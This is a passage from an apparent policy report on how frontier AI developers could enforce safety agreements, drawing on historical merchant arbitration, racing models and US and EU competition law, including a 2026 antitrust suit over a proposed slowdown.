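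The solution is a judge who keeps records but cannot seize anything. Before a deal, each trader may pay the judge a fee to learn whether the other has any unpaid judgments. Only a trader who has paid this fee may complain to the judge, at some cost, if the other cheats. In the basic version, the judge always finds the truth and orders the cheat to pay damages. If the cheat refuses, the judge records the debt, and honest traders who ask about the cheat will no longer deal with him.

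This arrangement keeps traders honest if

(1−Q)·d/(1−d) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α−1 and f(C)

Here Q is the fee, J the damages and C the cost of complaining. Paying J costs the cheat f(J), which may be more than J because wealth can lose value when it changes hands. Cheating an honest partner earns α instead of 1. The left-hand side repeats the basic condition that a cheat pays only if paying costs no more than losing all future trade, which is worth 1−Q in each period. The right-hand side sets the minimum damages, which must wipe out the extra profit from cheating and also cover the victim's cost of complaining, since otherwise nobody would complain.

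In their most demanding example, cheating earns 7 instead of 1, the fee takes a third of the honest profit, a complaint costs 3, and half of any penalty the cheat pays is lost. A penalty of 6 wipes out the extra profit from cheating and leaves the victim with 3, just enough to cover the complaint. With a discount factor of 0.9, future trade is worth nine times the two-thirds left after the fee, which is also 6, so the cheat is just willing to pay. The system would fail if cheating earned any more.

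Checking a partner's record helps all traders because it punishes cheats, but only the trader who checks pays the fee. The judge hears complaints only from traders who have paid it, which gives each trader a selfish reason to check.

Judges can be corrupt. Milgrom and colleagues show that a judge who threatens to damage honest traders' reputations may lose more in fees than he gains in bribes. They think the hardest corruption to prevent would be a judge taking money to hide an unpaid judgment. A tribunal for AI developers could reduce that danger by publishing its register, so that outsiders would notice if an entry disappeared.

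The model shows that private judges without police could have supported trade, but not that they did. Milgrom and colleagues took their history partly from Benson. Edwards and Ogilvie's *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* found that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs.

### The Maghribi traders

The economist Avner Greif argued that the Maghribis, Jewish traders in the eleventh-century Muslim Mediterranean, punished cheats together. Many of their letters survive because they left them in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. The traders sent goods to agents overseas, who could steal them or lie about the sale price. In Greif's account, the traders formed a "coalition", and an agent who cheated one member could expect to lose the business of the others.

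Edwards and Ogilvie reply in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012) that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They say the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents, and that only some of them belonged to a network of trusted associates.

Much of the argument concerns Abūn ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem, whom others accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. Greif wrote that merchants as far away as Sicily stopped using him as an agent. Edwards and Ogilvie objected that the accusation was made in a court of law, that it was about robbing the government, and that the traders who rebuked him were about 315 miles away, much nearer than Sicily. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, answers that the word they read as "court" is *majlis*, which could mean any gathering place. He adds that Abūn only feared trouble with the government.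 In his letter, Abūn complains that nobody has been repudiated as much as he has, and that his correspondent is ashamed to receive his letters.

That letter is good evidence that traders shunned a man who had not cheated them personally, but much weaker evidence of a standing coalition with shared rules. Greif also says he never denied that the Maghribis used courts, and that courts helped the reputation system by making dishonesty public. According to his timeline of the dispute, *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, his critics argued in 2008 that the courts were the main means of enforcement, but by 2012 held that the evidence could not show how important the courts were. Greif is not a neutral source, but the two sides now seem to disagree mainly about how much enforcement depended on reputation and how much on law.

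Abūn's later life shows the danger of relying on reputation alone. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, found that he cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his network. If AI developers shunned one another because of rumours, an innocent company could suffer in the same way. Arbitrators could publish a finding that it had done nothing wrong, but Abūn's case suggests that this would not repair all the damage.

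### Diamonds and cotton

The evidence from modern trades is much fuller. In *Opting Out of the Legal System*, Bernstein (1992) studied the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which then had 2,000 members. Members could make a binding deal with a handshake and the words *mazel u'broche*. They had to take disputes with other members to the club's arbitrators, and those who went to court instead risked a fine or expulsion. About 85% of the roughly 150 disputes a year ended in compulsory conciliation.

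The diamond dealers' club kept a case secret as long as the loser paid. If he had not paid within ten working days, the club posted the decision in its clubroom with his photograph and told the other exchanges in a world federation of twenty. Dealers therefore had a strong reason to pay promptly. An AI safety agreement could not offer quite the same secrecy in return for payment, since outsiders may need to know about a breach even after the developer has paid for it.

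The club suspended members more often than it expelled them. An expelled dealer might feel he had nothing left to lose and sue the club, whereas a suspended one still hoped to return. Many members were Orthodox Jews, and the club had a synagogue, kosher restaurants and committees that visited the sick, so a dealer who broke his word could lose religious and social ties as well as his trade. The club's arbitrators sometimes took a dealer who refused to pay to a rabbinical court, which could ban him from the Jewish community.

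In the early 1980s the diamond dealers' club expelled Martin Rapaport. The official reason was that he had insulted the industry in the press, but Bernstein says the real reason was that he published a list of diamond prices. The club took him back after dealers found the list useful and federal competition officials began to investigate the club, and he later became one of its arbitrators. Bernstein concludes that the club's penalties work only when they give traders information they value, such as that a dealer does not pay. AI developers would likewise struggle to turn customers against a company that had broken a rule the customers thought pointless.

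Dealers usually sold the largest stones at public auction rather than relying on reputation, partly because one such stone might tempt someone to cheat and accept the consequences.

*Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (Bernstein, 2001) describes a similar system among American cotton merchants. The Memphis Cotton Exchange had ninety member firms, which typically handled about three-quarters of the country's cotton trade. It could expel a member for ignoring an arbitration award, and the trade publicised expulsions widely. Three banks financed more than 85% of the operations of all but the largest merchants. They asked about a borrower's reputation and charged more if it was poor. One merchant said the banks had "veto power" over whom merchants dealt with.

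The textile mills that bought the cotton had their own association, which did not expel members for ignoring awards. Bernstein suggests that expulsion would have been a weak penalty, because a mill could make money without being a member. But there were few mills, so news of an unpaid award spread quickly among merchants and banks. Sellers might then all refuse to deal with the mill, or might demand a higher price or cash before delivery.

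The exchange worked to keep its members on friendly terms. It sponsored a debutante ball, golf and domino tournaments, and an annual carnival that people compared to Mardi Gras. Merchants also took mill buyers hunting. A merchant who cheated risked losing friends as well as customers. But close-knit groups also exclude people, and the carnival declined amid charges of class and racial elitism. If AI developers relied on personal ties between their executives, newcomers and foreign companies could make similar complaints.

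Cotton traders were also more forgiving than a strict boycott would allow. Bad weather or a storage problem can make a delivery fall short, and the buyer often cannot tell bad luck from cheating. Bernstein found that members of the exchange commonly overlooked a few failures before going to arbitration, and some mills would deal with a merchant again a season or two after taking him to arbitration. The arbitrators applied the written contract strictly and ignored any past leniency, so a trader could forgive one late delivery without losing the right to object to the next. Developers could copy this by stating in their agreement that overlooking one late incident report does not excuse another.

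Forgiveness works less well when the parties do not expect to trade again. In 54% of the 28 cases between merchants and mills that one cotton tribunal heard from 1975 to 1996, the parties clearly did not intend to deal with each other again, most often because one was in financial trouble, was closing an office or had changed hands. The trade still had some leverage over bankrupt merchants, because they had to rejoin an association to return to business. In practice, that meant repaying other members in full, even if a bankruptcy court had cancelled the debts.

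### When one developer might win for good

Frontier developers also have reputations to lose, and there are few enough of them that they can remember who has cheated. They would need a judge mainly to determine whether a developer had breached the standards.

However, AI developers trade little with one another, with exceptions such as Google's dealings with Anthropic. Most would hardly miss a rival's business, and a rival would be glad to take their customers. They resemble the cotton mills more than the diamond dealers in this respect. Refusals by suppliers, insurers, customers and staff would hurt them, so these groups would have to consult a register of unpaid awards.

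An AI developer might also gain a lead that nobody could overcome, whereas no diamond dealer can win the whole diamond trade. If there is a 30% chance each year that some developer does this and the contest ends, a penalty planned for next year has only a 70% chance of mattering. The discount factor then falls from 0.95 to 0.665 (0.95 × 0.7), and the largest gain that expulsion can deter falls from 19L to about 2L.

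The last column of the table covers the earlier example of a company that expected a secretly trained model to give it a lead worth $200 billion. All the numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real chance of a decisive lead.

| Chance each year that the contest ends | Discount factor | Largest gain that expulsion deters | Yearly loss needed to deter a $200 billion gain |
|---|---|---|---|
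| 0% | 0.95 | 19L | $10.5 billion |
| 10% | 0.855 | 5.9L | $34 billion |
| 30% | 0.665 | 2.0L | $101 billion |
| 50% | 0.475 | 0.9L | $221 billion |

These figures assume that the other developers are certain to notice the breach and that the losses begin a year after it. If the losses began two years after it, the limit in the 30% row would fall to 1.3L. As with fines, the loss would have to be larger to deter a breach that is easy to hide, so inspection would still be needed. Expulsion also cannot take away more than all of the company's future profits, much of which its market value may already include. Its advantage over a fine is that nobody has to seize and sell the company's assets.

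The threat of expulsion or a damaged reputation is weakest against a company that expects to lose to its competitors. If its managers believe that a rival will be too far ahead to catch within two years, they have little future business to protect and may risk breaking the standards.

A breach could also end the agreement for everyone. If A released a model early and the others responded by dropping the sixty-day test, they could no longer expel A because the agreement would not exist. Fear of this might deter A if it valued the common rule. But the others would lose the rule too, so they might prefer to overlook the breach, and A could count on that. In the traders' game, by contrast, a merchant gains by punishing a cheat. And if A's model caused a large enough disaster, there might be no later period in which to punish anyone.

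Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a contest with a single decisive winner in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a skill level and chooses how cautious to be, from 0 to 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus caution wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's caution. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1−e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing to that rival.

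Suppose two teams know each other's skill and one is ahead by 0.2. The other team will win by being less careful if the leader's caution exceeds the lead divided by the teams' enmity, e. If e is 1, meaning the teams regard losing as no better than disaster, the leader's caution can be at most 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.4, the leader's caution rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can be fully cautious.

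Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, uses the finding about enmity to argue that developers should work together, since this could make them less hostile. Expulsion could do the opposite, because a company that its rivals had shut out would probably mind losing to them more and so race less cautiously. This is another reason to prefer suspension with a clear way back.

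Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. Inspectors should therefore tell the other members whether a company has followed the rules, without revealing how strong its unreleased models are. Armstrong's model has no inspectors, contracts or later rounds, so it cannot show whether an agreement would hold. But it explains why a company might cut corners even though it fears a disaster as much as anyone.

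### What a developer could lose

Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share information about flaws and threats, and an association could stop sending it to a member that broke the rules. This would be easy to do, but it would cost the member far less than $100 billion a year. It would also be dangerous, because the company might fail to fix a flaw that criminals could use against its customers or the public. The association should keep sending safety warnings to everyone, including companies it has expelled. It could instead suspend the offender's vote on new standards, which is a mild penalty but puts nobody else at risk.

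Insurers could refuse to cover a developer that has not paid an award against it. That would matter if the law or large customers required insurance, but otherwise a rich company could do without it, and many insurers are already reluctant to cover AI. Cancelling a policy would also leave future victims with one less source of compensation. Raising the premium seems better, since it works like the cotton banks' higher interest rates and can be reversed once the company complies.

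Staff may be harder to replace than insurance. Leading researchers are scarce, rivals offer them very large pay packages, and the employees who signed the letter about competitive pressure evidently care how fast their companies move. If arbitrators published a finding that a developer had secretly skipped its tests, some researchers might leave and some recruits might go elsewhere. The developer could not easily regain their trust by offering more money. But this penalty is hard to predict, and nobody could order it or set its size. Employees who own shares would lose money if their company fell behind, and a company that seemed about to win might attract more people than it lost. Staff would also have to learn about the breach, which is another reason to publish awards.

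Governments could refuse to buy from a developer until it obeyed an award. This might be a small loss for a company that sells mainly to consumers, though other customers could take it as a warning. A government may also make an exception for a developer that supplies its army. Chinese developers would lose little if the American government refused to buy from them, and the same is true of most American developers and the Chinese government. Exclusion from the Champagne fairs was a stronger penalty because so much trade passed through them. A merchant who cheated at a smaller fair could still trade in Champagne, and a developer excluded in one country might similarly rely on its business in another.

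Computing power is probably the only one of these benefits whose loss could cost a leading developer $100 billion a year. Suppliers of chips and cloud computing could require developers to obey arbitration awards on safety as a condition of supply. The diamond trade offers a precedent. When Bernstein studied it, the De Beers cartel controlled 80 to 85% of the world's rough diamonds and sold them to between 150 and 200 selected dealers. It monitored their behaviour and gave better stones to those who followed its rules. The organisations behind the trade also made clear to manufacturers in new diamond centres that a steady supply depended on setting up exchanges with arbitration.

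But De Beers wanted to control the market, while a chip maker mostly wants to sell chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and also develop AI models, so they might be too hard on a rival or too easy on a company they had invested in. Developers that own their data centres would be safe for a while, because nobody could take back chips they had already bought, and Google also designs some of its own chips.

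Suddenly cutting off a developer could also harm many innocent users of its models, including hospitals and businesses. Suppliers could reduce that harm by refusing to provide new chips and computing time for training while keeping existing services running. The developer would then have time to comply, although a company close to a decisive lead might need only the computers it already had. Each supplier would have to make compliance a condition of its contracts before any dispute arose. A joint refusal by suppliers or rival developers might be an illegal group boycott.

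## Competition law: when rivals may agree to hold back

Parts of a safety agreement other than a joint refusal to supply could also be illegal. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and some safety standards would require developers to make such an agreement. If the leading AI developers all keep new models off the market for sixty days, customers wait longer for products than they would under competition. Steel makers that jointly closed their mills for two months would be running a cartel, and developers would have to convince a court that their case is different.

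### Automatic illegality and the rule of reason

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, it would outlaw almost every contract, since a Romanian seller who promises wheat to an Egyptian miller can no longer sell it to anyone else. American courts therefore interpret it as forbidding only unreasonable restraints.

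Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually illegal per se, meaning that once a plaintiff proves the agreement, the court does not consider the reasons for it. Judges may strike down a few harmless agreements this way, but they accept that risk because agreements of these kinds so rarely help customers.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. In 1918 the Supreme Court used this test to uphold a rule of the Chicago Board of Trade, a grain exchange. After the day's session, members could buy grain still on its way to Chicago only at that session's closing price. Although the rule resembled price fixing, it covered a small part of the trade for a few hours, and the Court thought it made the market more open.

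Judges sometimes apply the rule of reason even to limits on output, if the product could not exist without some agreement. College football teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of the game. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court considered the NCAA's reasons for limiting televised games but struck the limits down. AI developers would find it hard to use this exception, because none of them needs a rival's agreement to build a model.

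A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case receives three times the proven loss (treble damages). The Department of Justice can prosecute, and executives can go to prison for up to ten years. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states can also sue. But businesses and individuals bring most American antitrust cases, so a developer could still end up in court even if federal officials supported it.

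### The engineers' safety defence

Developers would reply that their agreement protects the public. The Supreme Court heard that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics stopped members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would reward engineers who cut corners, which could lead to unsafe structures.

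The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had judged in passing the Act that competition gives the public better goods and services, and the Court would not reconsider that judgment for one profession. It therefore did not need to decide whether the society was right about engineering. Many ordinary products can injure people, so an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

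This is a bad precedent for AI developers, though they could adopt a narrower rule than the engineers did. The society banned bidding on every project, however simple, whereas a developer might promise only to hold back a model that had failed a particular test. The Court also left the society free to propose a rule aimed at deceptively low bids. By the same reasoning, developers could probably agree not to make false claims about their testing.

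Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient towards AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not their customers. That is a good moral argument, but to accept it judges would have to weigh lives against competition, which they declined to do in 1978. Developers would do better to argue that shared tests make models easier to compare and customers more willing to buy. Those are benefits to competition itself, so a court can consider them under the rule of reason. This argument would support a common test much more easily than a long halt in training.

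### Article 101 and European standards

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment", and a joint limit on training closely fits that description. Forbidden agreements are void, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

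However, Article 101 has an exemption that the Sherman Act lacks. An agreement is lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it has to, and leaves substantial competition. The Commission applied this test to an agreement among European makers of washing machines to stop making and importing their least efficient models. It allowed the agreement in a decision published in 2000, estimating that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of buying more efficient machines.

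In 2021 the Commission reached the opposite result and fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million. Together with Daimler, they had agreed on the size of the tanks for a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, and had avoided competing to clean the exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the others.

An agreement to keep a dangerous model off the market has something in common with the washing-machine agreement. But an agreement that nobody would test for longer than sixty days would be more like the car makers' agreement. Developers should therefore agree on minimum standards and leave every member free to do more.

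Industry standards carry less legal risk in Europe. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard normally does not restrict competition if anyone affected may take part in drafting it, the procedure is transparent, companies can obtain the standard on fair terms, and nobody has to comply with it. The last condition is a problem for a binding safety agreement. However, the guidelines allow sustainability standards to bind the companies that choose to join. The Commission had in mind matters such as pollution, human rights and animal welfare, so developers would have to argue that AI safety also counts as sustainability. If their combined market share exceeded 20%, they would also have to show that the standard did not significantly raise prices or reduce quality.

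### From a voluntary pause to a binding one

Coordinated pausing, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, shows how legal risk depends on what developers promise. Suppose one developer tests a new model and finds that it can help novices make a biological weapon. That developer stops training the model, holds back similar models and does not publish the related research. The other developers learn of the result and do the same. Researchers then investigate the danger and add safeguards, and work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

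Alaga and Schuett described four ways to organise this, and Felstead assessed each under the Sherman Act. The table's last column adds a judgment of how well each would hold.

| Version | What developers promise | Risk under Section 1 | Would it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing; each decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement | Probably not for long |
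| Shared auditor | Each promises the auditor to pause if its own or another developer's model fails | Substantial, with a plausible case for the rule of reason | Perhaps, if the auditor has real access |
| Pausing agreement | They promise one another to pause, and hire an outside tester | High; a court could treat it as a plain limit on output | More likely, if arbitrators can impose penalties |
| Legal requirement | Nothing to one another; they obey the law | None | Yes, for companies the law can reach |

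A company that decides on its own to pause faces little risk under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which requires an agreement. Two companies may even watch each other and make the same choice, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour alone is not enough to bring a Section 1 case.

With a shared auditor, each developer signs a contract with the auditor and none signs with a rival. But if one developer's failed test requires another to stop work, the separate contracts still limit the second developer's output because of its rival's result. In 2013 a federal judge found that Apple had used a similar arrangement to organise a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers, each of which had signed its own contract with Apple. Developers would have a stronger defence if the auditor used objective tests and had no discretion over who must stop.

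Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective (commitment, notification, verification and penalties) are also evidence of an agreement. A written rulebook and a record of decisions help arbitrators in the diamond trade treat everyone alike, but for AI developers the same documents could be a plaintiff's strongest evidence. An informal understanding would be harder to prove in court, but a developer could not ask an arbitrator to enforce it.

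A promise by one company can also become an agreement later. OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI does. Felstead notes that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but would presumably need the other project's consent to assist it. The two companies would then have an agreement under which OpenAI stops making a rival product.

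Other forms of cooperation are less risky. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's publicly released models, which limited nobody's output. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of the authorities may have kept them from testing unreleased models. Exchanging details of unreleased products could help rivals coordinate their launches, so an outside evaluator should receive those details instead. Developers should also avoid any agreement on price, since even a minimum price meant to pay for safety research could be illegal per se.

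### The September call and the lawsuit

In July 2026 the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. Their request raised no competition problem, because American law protects joint requests for government action, even if that action would reduce competition.

Amodei's essay of 12 September was more delicate because it also called for rival companies to coordinate. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that he wanted the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

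Altman, who had endorsed the essay along with Musk and Hassabis, said two days later that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working for several weeks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a standards body.

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic* they allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and they ask for treble damages and an order for the companies to stop.

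According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait as proof of intent. A developer that asks whether a safety agreement is legal may therefore be giving evidence against itself, which could discourage others from asking.

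Still, the public statements look like fairly weak evidence of an agreement to slow down. A company can praise an essay without accepting a limit, and none of the reported replies named a date or a rate of progress. A standards body can also test models without fixing how fast companies build them. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, two months after the previous version. The plaintiffs could argue that it would have come sooner without the agreement, but they would have to prove this to collect damages. They would need to show only a threat of harm to get an injunction.

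A signed agreement would give later plaintiffs a much easier case. Suppose 20 million people each pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a sixty-day delay made their subscriptions 10% less valuable. Each subscriber loses $4 over the two months, so the total loss is $80 million, and treble damages come to $240 million. The companies would then owe almost as much for keeping the rule as the $250 million charge for A's early release in the earlier example. American law would also let the plaintiffs collect the whole sum from any one company.

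The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. The plaintiffs do not object to safety rules themselves, and Fortune reports that they accept the companies' right to ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and then, on 29 September, signed the White House accord with six developers. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is fairly safe under competition law because its signatories make no promises to one another.

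Trump's signature would not protect a stricter agreement. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies defended their plan to raise petrol prices by arguing that federal officials had known about it. The Supreme Court said that officials who "winked at" a plan could not make it legal.

### Whether to grant a waiver

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of AI companies that want both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration has called the companies' bid "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This exemption would be much broader than Amodei's narrow waiver for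 conversations, and some of the disagreement may come from people discussing different requests.

Critics outside the government share the suspicion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Karpf notes that Anthropic called for a slowdown while preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays in front.

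But a slowdown also lets companies outside the agreement catch up, so the leader loses some of its lead. A waiver would protect incumbents mainly if it let them exclude newcomers or impose costs that only large companies could bear. Congress could reduce that danger by limiting a waiver to named safety subjects, opening the meetings to smaller developers and publishing the results.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) gives good reason to insist on such conditions. The US Supreme Court case concerned an American fire-safety code for buildings. Makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the code, so they recruited 230 people to join the fire-safety association and vote against it. The proposal to allow plastic failed by 394 votes to 390. The Court refused the steel companies immunity from antitrust law. Some people may have sincerely thought plastic conduit was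 dangerous, but the steel companies also stood to lose sales if the code allowed it.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the authorities would help. The Chamber represents businesses, though its panel comes from across the political spectrum. One expert who wanted no exemption favoured regulating developers directly, arguing that the companies had shown they lacked the incentives to keep AI safe. Another warned that letting officials balance safety against competition could lead them to weigh other social and economic aims too. At least one thought explicit coordination did need an exemption or guidance.

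The case for leaving competition law unchanged is that it already gives developers enough room to cooperate on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that several existing routes allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests. One member of the Chamber's panel thought a standard-setting organisation might be enough. A 1993 statute, which Congress extended to such organisations in 2004, requires courts to judge their standards work under the rule of reason. The planned Standards Authority might qualify for this protection if its procedures were open and balanced, but the companies taking part in it would not be covered.

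Companies have had little official guidance on when rivals may cooperate. In December 2024 the Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Ferguson, then an ordinary FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. The two agencies later opened a public inquiry, and by July 2026 they were working on a new version, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Several of the Chamber's experts wanted to restore the old "safety zones", in which companies could cooperate with little fear of an antitrust case. In mid-November the experts still described guidance on AI safety as something the agencies had yet to provide.

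Developers could also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department aimed to answer some requests within seven days. But neither a letter nor new guidelines would stop subscribers or a state attorney general from suing. Guidance is probably enough for shared tests and incident reports, because the legal risk is modest. Developers would need protection in a statute for a joint delay or a halt in training.

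The statute that protects joint research excludes agreements to restrict output, and Felstead proposes changing it. Congress could allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a specific danger, under a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review. It could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks without breaching antitrust law. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI developers because their industry is already concentrated.

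The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War era, also allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies, and companies that follow them have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 for the supply of medical equipment. It might suit some AI safety rules, but an administration that talks of companies using such rules to keep out competitors seems unlikely to offer it.

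The simplest protection would be a law that required the delay. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so Amodei's November proposals for legislation would avoid much of the problem.

### Whether arbitrators can decide

Suppose B takes A to arbitration for skipping the sixty-day test, and A replies that the rule amounted to an illegal cartel. A has a strong incentive to attack the agreement because it broke it.

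Arbitrators can hear this defence. In *Mitsubishi v. Soler* (1985), a Puerto Rican car dealer whose contract sent disputes to arbitration in Japan accused Mitsubishi of conspiring to divide markets. The US Supreme Court held that the arbitrators could decide the antitrust claim. It added that American courts asked to enforce the award could check that the arbitrators had dealt with the claim. If the arbitrators had ignored American antitrust law, a court could refuse to enforce the award on the public-policy ground in Article V of the New York Convention.

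American courts do not necessarily re-examine antitrust questions that arbitrators have decided. In *Baxter v. Abbott* (2003), a dispute over an anaesthetic, a federal appeals court enforced an award although the losing company argued that complying would violate antitrust law. The arbitrators had rejected that argument, and most of the judges thought this settled the matter between the two companies. Customers and the authorities could still sue, because they had not agreed to the arbitration. B might therefore win its award against A and then be sued alongside A in a case like *Buist*.

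European courts have a clearer duty to intervene. In *Eco Swiss v. Benetton* (1999), arbitrators in the Netherlands ordered Benetton to pay $23.75 million to a watchmaker whose licence it had ended early. Benetton then claimed that the licence illegally divided the European market, an issue neither side had raised during the arbitration. The EU's Court of Justice held that the ban now in Article 101 is a matter of public policy. National courts that annul awards for breaching national public policy must also annul those that breach Article 101. Countries may still set reasonable time limits for a challenge.

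The arbitrators should therefore raise competition law themselves if A and B do not. They should also explain why the rule is lawful, since a court is more likely to trust a reasoned answer. Choosing a seat outside Europe would not help much if B later had to collect the money in Ireland.

Developers can also limit the damage from one illegal clause. In *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), a buyer refused to pay for onions, arguing that the sale was part of a scheme to keep other onions off the Chicago futures market. The US Supreme Court made him pay because the sale itself was lawful, though it would not have enforced an illegal promise to withhold onions. Developers could likewise put their delay rule in a separate agreement from their security standards and incident reports. If a court struck down the delay rule, B could still enforce the rest.

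### Expulsion as a group boycott

Penalties need the same care as the rules. A supplier may normally decide on its own not to deal with a company, but a group boycott, in which several companies agree not to deal with another, can be illegal even if the target behaved badly.

The Fashion Originators' Guild once ran a private court for the American fashion industry and enforced its rules by boycott. Members refused to supply shops that sold copies of their dress designs. The guild sent people to look for copies, inspected members' books, held hearings and fined members that broke its rules. In 1941 the Supreme Court condemned the system, calling the guild an "extra-governmental agency" with its own tribunals. The result would have been the same even if copying designs had been unlawful. A group of AI developers that refused to deal with anyone who ignored its arbitration rulings on safety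 would look uncomfortably similar.

Later cases leave more room for ordinary expulsion. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that when a cooperative of office-supply shops expelled a member without a hearing, the expulsion was automatically illegal only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something shops needed to compete. An association of AI developers could therefore probably suspend a member's vote on new standards. A joint refusal to provide advanced chips or computing time would be much riskier legally, because no developer can compete without them.

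A fair procedure helps, but it does not make an illegal boycott lawful. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange made its members cut their telephone connections to a Texas securities dealer and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court ruled against the exchange, largely because it had given him no notice or hearing. Arbitration would at least give an accused AI developer both. But the exchange had duties under a federal statute to regulate its members, which gave it some basis for defending such penalties. A private association of AI developers would have no such statute to rely on.

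The safer course is to publish the award and let each supplier, insurer and customer decide for itself how to respond, as the cotton merchants' banks did. The association should not tell suppliers what to do, and suppliers should not discuss their response with one another. In Europe, it can be illegal for an association even to press outsiders not to sell products that fail its standard. Leaving the response to each firm would make the penalty less certain than an organised boycott would, because a chip maker that wanted the sale could ignore the award.

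## Private safety rules in garment factories, nuclear power and chemicals

Clothing brands have organised a boycott of the kind that competition law makes risky for AI developers. From 2013 onwards, more than 200 brands promised to stop buying from any factory in Bangladesh that refused to make its building safe. The boycott targeted suppliers, so the brands did not seem to be shutting out a competitor. Their agreement is the closest precedent for a binding safety contract between AI developers. American nuclear operators and chemical makers also wrote their own safety rules, with very different results.

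### A contract for safe factories

*Five Years After Rana Plaza* (Barrett, Baumann-Pauly and Gu, 2018) describes how, on 23 April 2013, workers noticed deep cracks in an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed five clothing factories. An engineer declared the building unsafe and the police ordered everyone out, but managers told the workers to return the next day or risk losing their jobs. The building collapsed on the morning of 24 April, killing more than 1,100 people.

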